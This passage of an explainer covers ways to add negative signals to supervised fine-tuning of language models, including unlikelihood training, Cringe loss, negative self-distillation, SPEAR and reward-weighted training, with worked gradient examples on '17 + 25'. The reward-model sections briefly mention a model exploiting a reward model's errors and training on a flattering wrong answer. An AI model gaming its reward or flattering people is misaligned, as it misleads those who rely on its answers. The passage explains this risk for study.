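# Supervised fine-tuning with more than good examples: negative examples, rewards, critiques and corrections

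## What supervised fine-tuning teaches and what signals it leaves out

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer takes a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and trains it further on demonstrations. Each demonstration is a prompt paired with a good answer, and the training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Before SFT, a model only continues text and may follow a question with more questions. Afterwards it tends to answer. In the *RLHF Book*, an online textbook on training language models with human feedback, Nathan Lambert places SFT first among the stages that follow pretraining.

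SFT is hard to skip. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning (training in which a model makes attempts and a score decides which attempts become more likely), describes a search agent that needed SFT first because without it none of the agent's output was well-formed enough to grade. The same paper says that imitation can teach whatever a person can demonstrate, but not what a person can only judge. Since 2019 researchers have kept the basic recipe and added judgments to it, in the form of tokens to avoid, scores, labels, rewritten answers, corrected mistakes and written criticism. The reason for adding them lies in the loss, the number that training tries to make small.

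### Probabilities and the SFT loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far (the prefix), it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

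Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The probabilities sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. To write an answer, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the SFT loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

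where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training averages this over many demonstrations and shifts the model's weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

Developers usually sum the loss over the answer's tokens only, a practice known as loss masking, though the model still reads the prompt. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 answer tokens, about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss would concern the prompt, so the model would mostly learn to reproduce requests.

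### One update on a three-token vocabulary

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 + 25?", the demonstration answers "42", and the vocabulary contains only the tokens "42", "32" and "forty-two". The model gives these tokens logits of 1, 2 and 0, so its most likely answer is "32", which comes from forgetting to carry the 1.

The gradient, which tells how the loss changes as each logit changes, has a simple form. For token $k$ it is $p_k - Q_k$, where $Q$ is the target distribution: 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other. An update subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 1 applied straight to the logits (real training takes far smaller steps and acts on the weights beneath), one update does this:

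| Token | Probability before | Gradient | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "42" (demonstrated) | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| "32" | 0.665 | +0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| "forty-two" | 0.090 | +0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The loss drops from 1.41 to 0.60, and the wrong answer, "32", loses nearly half its probability. "Forty-two" also loses probability, even though it is correct. If the model had started out favouring "forty-two" over "32", the two rows would have swapped places. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on editing facts stored in models, explains that the loss pushes down every token other than the target, right or wrong, in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it.

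### No signal about bad answers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Diversity or Precision?*. They treat each next-token prediction as a one-step reinforcement learning problem and derive the reward that the standard loss implies. The demonstrated token receives a reward of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to it. Every other token receives zero, and loses probability only because the probabilities must sum to 1. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a bad action often receives an explicit penalty.

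In principle, a large enough model with enough data would learn the right distribution from good examples alone. Tuan and Wang (2024) accept this in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, but they argue that real training meets neither condition and that earlier studies found gains from adding negative examples, meaning answers or tokens the model should become less likely to produce. Leaving out negative examples therefore matters in practice. A thousand correct sums do teach the model something about the wrong answer 32, but slowly and indirectly, whereas marking 32 as wrong would give it that information immediately.

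### Mediocre and excellent answers count alike

Suppose the training data contain two worked solutions to the same addition problem. One carries the 1 and gets 42. The other rambles for a page, makes two mistakes that cancel out, and also gets 42. The loss is a sum over tokens that weights each one equally, so the rambling solution contributes more terms than the short, correct one.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, trace the problem to the target $Q$. Placing all of it on the observed token amounts to assuming that this token is the only right continuation, when most prompts allow several phrasings and routes to the answer. They propose keeping a share $\gamma$ on the observed token and giving the rest to plausible alternatives. In the example above, a target of 0.8 on "42" and 0.2 on "forty-two" would change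 the gradient for "forty-two" from +0.09 to −0.11, so the update would raise its probability and still lower that of "32". Their own method sets $\gamma$ to the probability the model already gives the observed token and fills the remainder with a blend of the model's predictions and a teacher model's. They report that this method consistently did better across ten combinations of reasoning dataset and model, which suggests that the rigid target hurts performance, at least for reasoning data.

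In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint to individual tokens. They argue that most of the training signal goes to easy tokens, such as stock phrases and syntax, which vastly outnumber the few tokens that determine whether an argument is correct. The gradient formula weakens this argument somewhat, because a token the model already predicts with probability 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. Easy tokens can therefore dominate only through their number, or early in training, before the model has learned them.

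Developers can also keep the loss unchanged and remove weak demonstrations before training. Shen and colleagues cite LIMA, a 2023 project that reported strong results from only about a thousand carefully chosen examples. Filtering helps, but it only sorts examples into good and bad, and the model can't learn anything from the ones that are discarded.

### Training on prefixes that someone else wrote

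During training, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different. When it generates text, it predicts each token from the ones it has already written. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

Suppose a model works through the sum digit by digit, writes "7 + 5 = 12, write down the 2", drops the carry, and goes on with "1 + 2 = 3". Every demonstration carries the 1 correctly, so training never covers what to write after a dropped carry. Shen and colleagues conclude that under SFT the model never learns to recover from failure, because every prefix it trains on is correct.

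*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a theoretical basis for this worry. It considers a student model that imitates a teacher with a small average error $\epsilon$ per token, measured on the teacher's prefixes. Once the student writes its own prefixes, the total divergence between the two can grow as $L^2\epsilon$, where $L$ is the length of the answer, so doubling the length can quadruple the divergence. This is a worst case, and many small mistakes in ordinary text do no harm. The problem matters in long chains of reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

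On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data is text from any other source. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the next action, which here is the model. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* notes that people who train on preferences often use "on-policy" more loosely, to include text from the model's starting checkpoint, although the model has changed since. Ordinary SFT is off-policy even by this looser definition.

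On-policy data is not always better than outside text. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that outside text can show a model behaviour it would almost never produce alone, whereas training on its own samples mostly improves what it can already do. For example, a model that never carries the 1 in addition will not learn to do so from its own sums. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes another problem, which arises when a teacher comments on the student's text. If the student has strayed far enough, the teacher's guidance on that text also becomes unreliable.

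### Seven kinds of extra signal

Return to the model that answers "What is 17 + 25?" with 32. A developer who wants to use this failure has several options.

- A bad token. Someone marks "32" as a token to avoid, which makes it a negative example. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − *p*), then grows with the probability *p* that the model gives it.
- A score. A grader gives 32 a 0 and 42 a 1, and training multiplies each answer's loss by a weight that depends on its score.
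- A label. The training prompt for 32 carries the words "quality: low" and the prompt for 42 "quality: high". In use, the developer always asks for high.
- A revision. A person or a model rewrites 32 as 42, and the model trains on the rewritten answer.
- A correction trace. The training text contains the mistake and its repair: "17 + 25 = 32. No, 7 + 5 is 12, so carry the 1. The answer is 42."
- A critique. The text judges the answer: "32 is wrong because it drops the 1 carried from the units column."
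- A preference pair. An annotator sees 42 and 32 side by side and marks 42 as chosen and 32 as rejected.

These signals differ in how much information they contain. A preference pair shows which answer is better but not by how much, so preferring 42 to 32 looks the same as preferring 42 to 41. A score measures the difference but doesn't locate the fault. A critique locates and explains the fault, but the model still has to turn the explanation into a better answer, and much of the difficulty with critiques lies in that step. More informative signals also take annotators longer to produce. Picking the better of two answers takes seconds, while explaining a subtle error in a proof may take an hour.

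### Reward models, reference models and KL divergence

A calculator can check a sum, but no automatic check exists for a letter of condolence. For such tasks, developers train a reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers, usually from human judgments. The most common type, the Bradley-Terry reward model, learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. The RLHF Book describes its output as the probability that a text resembles the preferred texts in the training comparisons. This score is an estimate of human preferences and contains errors, which a model can learn to exploit if it is trained heavily to raise the score.

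To limit the damage, developers often keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and discourage the new model from straying too far from it. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. In the three-token example, the divergence of the distribution after the update from the one before is 0.22. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.21. The two directions generally give different values, and in other cases the gap is much larger.

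Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies his book, shows that the direction of the KL divergence depends on where the samples come from. Minimising the SFT loss minimises the divergence from the data to the model, with samples from the data. This heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to anything in the data, so the model spreads out to cover all of it, good and bad. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, with samples from the model itself, toward a version of the reference model tilted in favour of high-reward answers. Such a model can concentrate on a few good answers and ignore the rest. Lambert adds that in 2026 the penalty is going out of use for models that use tools over many steps, citing GLM-5, whose developers removed it, and Kimi K3, which is trained without a reference model.

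### Which signal each family of methods needs

The table below compares the method families. Its last column covers only loss terms that single out an unwanted token or answer and lower its probability, not the drop that softmax forces on every other token when one token's probability rises. Tuan and Wang's analysis shows that plain likelihood training takes probability from all other tokens, while direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss on chosen and rejected answers, mostly moves it from the rejected token to the chosen one. In several families the loss raises the probability of faulty text, so something else has to keep that text out of the model's normal answers.

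| Method family | Signal it needs | Usual supplier | Does the loss push a probability down directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | Good answers only | People or a stronger model | No |
| Unlikelihood training | Tokens or answers to avoid | A simple rule (for example, words already used in the text), a classifier or an annotator | Yes |
| Reward-weighted training | A score for each answer | A reward model, an automatic checker or human raters | Only if some weights are negative |
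| Conditional fine-tuning | A label in the prompt | Human raters or a reward model | No; weak answers gain probability under a low label |
| Training on revised responses | A repaired version of a faulty answer | A person or a model, often after feedback | No |
| Preference optimization | A preference pair | Human or model judges | Yes, for the rejected answer |
| Training on correction traces | A wrong attempt and its repair | The model's own errors or planted ones, with a repair from a person or model | No; the wrong attempt gains probability unless masked |
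| Marking bad examples in the data | A tag, a mask or an instruction that accounts for the bad text | A classifier, an annotator or the developer | No |
| Training on critiques | A text that judges an answer | A stronger model or a person | No |
| Self-distillation from feedback | Feedback in the prompt during training | A user, a checker or a model | Through the target, which is lower for tokens that the feedback makes less likely |

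## Lowering the probability of unwanted tokens, from 2019

Unlikelihood training keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. It was developed to reduce repetition. In 2019, language models often fell into loops when they continued a text with the most probable words. One model, asked to continue a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages, alternated between Spanish and Italian a few times and then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit.

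Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, measured repetition in a 16-layer model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it 50 words of an article and had it write the next 100 by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In these continuations, 43% of four-word sequences repeated an earlier one, compared with 0.5% in the human text. Across the validation set, the model's top predictions included about 11,600 different words, while the actual next words included 18,900.

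Developers could already hide the loops by sampling from the more probable tokens instead of always taking the top one, or by forbidding the model to write the same phrase twice. Neither fix changes the probabilities that produce the loops, and Welleck and colleagues argue that the SFT loss is a main reason those probabilities are wrong. The loss scores the whole distribution and depends little on which token is most probable, but greedy decoding uses only that token.

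### A penalty on words already in the text

At each position the method keeps the usual loss on the correct next token $x_t$ and adds a penalty for a set $C$ of negative candidates, tokens that the model should avoid there:

$$L = -\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the set $C$, Welleck and colleagues take every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. This needs no annotator, because the negatives come from the text itself. The exception is needed because good writing often repeats words, and the model must still learn to write "the" where it belongs. Common words have nearly always appeared earlier in the passage, so the penalty falls on them most often, which also works against the model's narrow vocabulary.

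### The gradient on the logits

For one negative candidate $n$, softmax gives simple derivatives. Raising the candidate's own logit changes $p_n$ at the rate $p_n(1-p_n)$, and raising the logit of any other token $k$ changes it at the rate $-p_n p_k$. The derivative of $-\log(1-p_n)$ with respect to $p_n$ is $1/(1-p_n)$. Multiplying these gives the gradient of the penalty:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_n} = p_n, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_k} = -\,p_n \cdot \frac{p_k}{1-p_n} \quad (k \neq n)$$

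The fraction $p_k/(1-p_n)$ is token $k$'s share of the probability not on the candidate. So the penalty pushes the candidate's logit down by $p_n$ and the other logits up by a total of $p_n$, split in proportion to their current probabilities.

For the earlier prompt "What is 17 + 25?", suppose the model now gives probability 0.2 to "42", 0.6 to "32" and 0.2 to "forty-two". The demonstration is "42", the negative candidate is "32", and $\alpha = 1$. The penalty alone pushes the logit of "32" down by 0.6. The other two tokens each hold half of the remaining probability, so it pushes each of their logits up by 0.3. The ordinary loss adds pushes of +0.8 for "42", −0.6 for "32" and −0.2 for "forty-two". In the table, a positive number means the update raises the logit, and the last two columns show the probabilities after one step of size 1.

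| Token | Probability before | Push from likelihood alone | Push with unlikelihood | After likelihood alone | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "42" (correct) | 0.2 | +0.8 | +1.1 | 0.474 | 0.599 |
| "32" (negative) | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.351 | 0.180 |
| "forty-two" (other) | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.175 | 0.220 |

The penalty doubles the downward push on the wrong answer. It also pushes "forty-two" up instead of down, although that token appears explicitly in neither part of the loss. With $\alpha = 1$, this reversal happens whenever the candidate has more than half of the probability. The side effect is welcome here because "forty-two" is a correct answer, but if the third token were "23", it would rise by exactly as much.

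### Why not simply minimise log p?

There is a more obvious way to discourage a token. SFT minimises $-\log p$ for good tokens, so a developer could flip the sign and minimise $\log p$ for bad ones. Researchers often call this gradient ascent, and an ordinary SFT loss with a negative weight on the example amounts to the same thing. The gradient also flips its sign, so the push on the bad token's logit becomes $-(1-p)$, where the unlikelihood loss gives $-p$. The difference is largest at the extremes:

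| Probability of the bad token | Unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p) | Downward push | Negated log-likelihood, log p | Downward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.9999 |

The gradient of the unlikelihood loss on an unwanted token's logit shrinks as the token becomes improbable, and the loss approaches its minimum of zero. Negated log-likelihood has no minimum. Its gradient on the logit is close to zero when the model gives the unwanted token a high probability, and largest when the token is already very unlikely. Each further step still lowers the loss, so training can keep distorting the weights long after the error is gone, unless another term in the objective limits how far the model changes.

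### Penalties on the model's own continuations

The token-level loss trains only on prefixes that people wrote, but loops arise in text that the model writes itself, where one repetition makes the next more likely. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version. The model reads 50 words from the training data and greedily writes 100 more. Any token it writes that belongs to a phrase it has already written becomes the negative candidate at that position. Half of the updates use this loss and half use the loss from the original training. This stage takes 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the original training.

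The results below are for held-out Wikipedia articles. They include both greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeated four-word runs, greedy | Repeated four-word runs, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
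| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | |

The sequence-level stage produced most of the reduction in repetition and barely raised perplexity. Another test suggests that training on the model's own text matters as much as the rule for choosing negatives. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens that the model generated, whether or not they were repeated, repetition under greedy decoding still fell from 42.9% to 25.3% on the validation set. This is probably because a random token in a looping text often belongs to the loop.

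On GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year, the sequence-level loss cut greedy repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%. Here the penalty did lead to higher perplexity than ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 20.75 to 15.82, while fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it only to 18.49.

Crowdworkers also judged which of two continuations was more natural, and they chose the model with both penalties over the likelihood-only model in 41 of 50 comparisons. This margin probably overstates the method's advantage. Workers were counted only if they passed two control questions, both of which required choosing human text over the likelihood-only model's greedy output. This excluded people who didn't mind that model's repetitions.

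The evidence that unlikelihood training beats the decoding fixes is weaker. Crowdworkers preferred it to random sampling in 47 of 80 cases and to a ban on repeated phrases in 50 of 84, but neither result is statistically significant. The claim that it beats both is based on the preferences of other language researchers, who chose it in 30 of 36 and 25 of 34 cases. Crowdworkers still preferred the human text to the best model in 46 of 72 cases.

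### From repetition to other faults

The penalty needs only a list of bad tokens, so researchers soon tried it on other faults, especially in dialogue. Tianxing He and James Glass had already used a related method in 2019 to stop dialogue models from giving generic or malicious replies. In 2020 Margaret Li and colleagues, including several inventors of unlikelihood training, applied the penalty to chatbots that contradict themselves. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, credit that work with reducing contradiction as well as repetition, and they cite a chatbot project from the same year in which the penalty made replies seem more human. SALT, covered in the section on revised responses, later took its negative tokens from human edits.

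Lagutin and colleagues saw that the method needs specific tokens to penalize. A repeated phrase provides them, but a toxic reply may contain no single bad word, only a bad score from a classifier that reads the whole text. They therefore added a reinforcement learning step that rewards an entire continuation, and tested it on repetition, where the reward is the share of four-word runs that are new. Training alternated between the ordinary loss, the sequence-level penalty and this reward. On a small GPT-2 model, repetition under greedy decoding fell from 5.6% with the penalty alone to 0.9% with all three, and perplexity stayed about the same. When the model instead sampled from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, both versions repeated themselves in under 1% of cases and the reward made no difference. They left toxicity to future work, so the experiment doesn't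 show whether the reward helps with faults that have no bad tokens to list.

Leonard Adolphs and colleagues addressed a different weakness with the Cringe loss in 2022. The unlikelihood penalty hands the probability it removes to every other token at once. The Cringe loss names a replacement. At each position in a bad reply, it draws an alternative token $a$ from the model's own most probable predictions and trains the model to rank it above the bad token $n$:

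$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a} + e^{z_n}}$$

The gradient changes only these two logits, by $p_n/(p_n + p_a)$ in opposite directions. In the example above, if "42" is drawn, the loss pushes "32" down by 0.75 and "42" up by 0.75, and leaves "forty-two" unchanged. The push fades once the alternative is clearly more probable, so like the unlikelihood loss, it stops by itself. The weakness is that nobody has checked the alternative, so the loss would raise "23" just as readily if it were drawn. The method also trains on good examples with the ordinary loss, and these have to correct such mistakes. Adolphs and colleagues also repeated the process, using the trained model to write new replies and a classifier to label them for the next round.

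### Wrong solutions as negative examples

By 2026 researchers were using the penalty on mathematical reasoning, where a program can check whether a final answer is right. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wanted to prepare a model for reinforcement learning by widening the range of solutions it would try. They selected 50,000 correct solutions, written by a stronger model, to which their own model assigned fairly low probability, and trained on these with the ordinary loss. They also collected 50,000 wrong solutions to which their model assigned very high probability, and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token in them. The correct and wrong solutions don't have to answer the same questions, as the two responses in a preference pair do.

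They tested several small models and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain SFT on randomly chosen solutions got 20.2% of single attempts right. Training on the selected correct solutions alone raised this to 26.2%, and adding the penalty on wrong solutions lowered it to 25.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 35.7%, 38.8% and 37.0%, in the same order. After reinforcement learning, the version with the penalty matched the version without it on the larger model, at 41.3%, and scored slightly higher on the smaller one, at 29.0% against 28.4%. Almost all of the gain came from the choice of good examples.

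The penalty may have added so little because Mu and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.0001. They kept it small because they expected larger weights to destabilise training, and their tests give this some support. On AIME 2024, a competition benchmark, the model scored 35.4% with a weight of 0.0001, 26.7% with 0.0003 and 30.2% with 0.0005. The middle weight did worst, so part of the difference may be noise.

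### Does the gradient explode?

Mu and colleagues explain the danger with the gradient formula. The gradient on every other token contains the factor $p_n/(1-p_n)$, which is 99 at $p_n = 0.99$ and grows without limit as $p_n$ approaches 1. They conclude that the gradients on the other tokens explode and overwrite what the model has learned from good examples. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, also warn of gradient explosions when the penalty falls on tokens the model is nearly certain of.

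The gradient on the logits stays bounded even though the loss grows without limit, because the large factor multiplies $p_k$, which shrinks as $p_n$ grows. Suppose the bad token has probability 0.99 and two other tokens have 0.005 each. Each of the two receives a push of 0.005 × 99 = 0.495, for a total of 0.99. When the bad token's probability is 0.9999, they receive 0.49995 each. The pushes on the other tokens always add up to $p_n$, as the earlier derivation shows, so no logit receives more than 1 in either direction. The ordinary SFT loss has the same bound. Pei and colleagues give the same result in their appendix for the penalised token, whose gradient is $p$ times a factor that never exceeds 1. The layers beneath the logits can still magnify the gradient, as they can with any loss.

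Mu and colleagues are right about a narrower point. If a token has a probability of 0.99, the SFT loss pushes its logit up by only 0.01 when the token is part of a demonstration, but the penalty pushes it down by 0.99 when the token is marked as bad. This matters a lot when a whole wrong solution serves as the negative example, because the mistake might be a single dropped carry, while most of the tokens are ordinary words, punctuation and correct steps that the model predicts with confidence. If 900 tokens of a 1,000-token solution have a probability of 0.99, the downward pushes on them add up to 891, compared with upward pushes of 9 if the same text were a demonstration.

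Rounding can also cause a numerical error. In a 16-bit format such as bfloat16, any $p$ above about 0.998 rounds to 1, which makes $\log(1-p)$ minus infinity. Developers can avoid this by computing $\log(1-p)$ from the logits of the other tokens, but the penalty can still fall on harmless tokens.

### Which tokens in a bad answer deserve the penalty?

Pei and colleagues try to find the harmful tokens by asking the model to reason badly. Their method, negative self-distillation, trains the model away from the predictions it makes with harmful information in the prompt, whereas ordinary self-distillation trains it toward the predictions it makes with helpful information. The model first solves a problem, then writes a short description of a student with a bad habit that would spoil the solution. For the sum above, this might be a student who adds each column and never carries.

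A frozen copy of the starting model then processes the solution twice, once with this description in the prompt and once without, and assigns each token a probability both times. If the description raises a token's probability, the increase becomes the weight of that token's penalty. For example, if the careless description raises the probability of "32" from 0.6 to 0.8, the weight is 0.2. An equals sign that has probability 0.99 both times gets a weight of 0, so it is not penalized.

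Pei and colleagues also replaced the unlikelihood loss with a bounded version. They passed it through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result simplifies to $1/(2-p)$. With $G$ as the weight, the push on the token's logit becomes

$$G \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{(2-p)^2}$$

This is largest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals $G/8$, and falls back to zero as $p$ approaches 1. The formula therefore protects punctuation, but it also protects confident mistakes. A KL term with a weight of 0.01 keeps the model near its starting point.

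The KL term was essential. When Pei and colleagues removed it, the model drifted away from the frozen copy and training collapsed at around the 120th step, even with the bounded penalty. The collapse probably came from updates that kept pushing the model away from unwanted outputs without pushing it toward anything else, rather than from large individual gradients, which the bounded penalty prevents.

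The full method needs no correct answers. It raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 7.5 points for a 4-billion one and 6.0 points for an 8-billion one. These models answered without a long stretch of reasoning first. With that reasoning switched on, the 4-billion model gained 3.0 points on average, and more than half of the total gain came from one benchmark, where its accuracy rose from 45.9% to 57.9%.

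Another experiment makes the explanation less certain. Pei and colleagues replaced the description of the careless student with an unrelated Wikipedia article and report that the method remained competitive. Because the article contains no faulty reasoning for the model to avoid, the gain may come partly from teaching the model to resist distraction in general, or from the weights picking out tokens that are sensitive to any change in the prompt.

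*Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes SPEAR, a method that selects tokens by their position and probability. It is designed for federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the copies. A user says whether an answer is satisfactory and, if not, gives a hint. The model then tries again, up to twice. A satisfactory answer becomes a demonstration for the original prompt, without the hint. A failed first answer becomes a negative example, with full weight if a later attempt succeeds and half weight otherwise.

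The penalty applies only to the last part of the failed answer, because Lee and colleagues found that faults are concentrated toward the end. Within that part, it applies only to tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold $\mu$. This is nearly the opposite of Pei and colleagues' bounded penalty, which spares the tokens the model is most certain of.

Lee and colleagues compared SPEAR with a version of SFT that uses the same feedback and the same good answers but no penalty. SPEAR raised average accuracy on four question-answering datasets from 62.7% to 69.6% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 63.9% to 70.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. More than half of each gain came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps. SFT without the penalty scored about 50% there, no better than random guessing, while SPEAR scored about 66%. On the science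 questions of ARC-Challenge, the Llama model improved by only 1.2 points. The hints were also generous for an imitation of real users, since on two of the datasets they included the first two or three words of the correct answer.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, as the loss approaches zero, the average log-probability of a good token exceeds that of a penalised one by at least log 4. The proof assumes that every penalised token still has a probability above the threshold. Under that assumption, however, the penalty keeps the loss well above zero, so the gap the theorem can guarantee is always smaller than log 4.

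Raising the threshold $\mu$ from 0.1 to 0.9 changed accuracy by less than four points on every dataset, except in one setting where results varied widely between runs. Even at 0.9, where only very confident tokens receive the penalty, the Llama model scored 66.2% on StrategyQA. Pei and colleagues regard tokens above 0.9 as mostly punctuation and set phrases. This is probably true in a long derivation, but at the end of a yes-or-no answer, one of these tokens is likely to be the wrong answer itself.

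## Weighting examples by reward, from 2020

The unlikelihood penalty works best when someone can identify the bad token, but often a developer has only a score for the whole answer. Reward-weighted training uses that score to weight the answer's loss, so a short, correct solution to 17 + 25 can count for more than a rambling one. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal used this method for robot control in 2007 and called it reward-weighted regression. Researchers have trained text generators with similar weights since 2020.

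### Why the weight is an exponential

To raise the reward without straying far from the reference model, a developer can look, for each prompt, for the distribution over answers $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much extra reward it takes to justify each unit of divergence. The best distribution is

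$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \log Z]$, and substitute it into the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and leave

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

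The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$, where the divergence is zero. Direct preference optimization starts from the same formula.

Nobody can list every possible answer to compute $Z$, so the developer fits a model $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi^*$ from samples. Minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$ to the model means maximising the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ under $\pi^*$. Since $\pi^*$ is the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, the developer can sample $N$ answers from the reference model and minimise

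$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i/\beta}\, \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This is the SFT loss with one weight per answer. The factor $1/Z$ has dropped out, which causes problems when the data contain more than one prompt.

The derivation also switches the direction of the KL divergence. The objective measures it from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, but the fitting step measures it from $\pi^*$ to the model. The switch makes no difference if the model can match $\pi^*$ exactly. If it can't, the fitted model spreads out to cover all of $\pi^*$, as in ordinary SFT. If the answers come from people instead of the reference model, the weights shift the human distribution toward high-reward answers, and the model learns to imitate that shifted distribution.

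### Four answers to one sum

Suppose the reference model gives four answers to "What is 17 + 25?", each with probability 0.25. A grader gives 0 to "32", 1 to "42" with no work, 2 to "42" with rambling work and 3 to "42" with short, correct work. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the target probabilities.

The last column of the table is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. It estimates how many equally weighted examples would be as useful as the weighted set.

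| $\beta$ | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Average reward | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.90 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 2.49 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 2.84 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 3.00 | 1.0 |

A smaller $\beta$ raises the average reward but uses less of the data. At $\beta = 0.1$, the developer pays for four answers and effectively trains on one. That is fine if the reward model is right about which answer is best, but if it mistakenly gave a reward of 3 to a flattering wrong answer, the developer would train almost entirely on that answer.

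The method's main limit is that all of its weights are positive. The answer "32" has a reward of 0 and a weight of 1, so its loss term pushes its probability up as much as plain SFT would. Its target probability falls from 0.25 to 0.03 only because the other answers are pushed up more. If "32" were the only answer sampled for this prompt, training would make it more likely. A negative weight would push it down, but an SFT loss with a negative weight is the negated log-likelihood from the previous section, which has no minimum.

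### The baseline for each prompt

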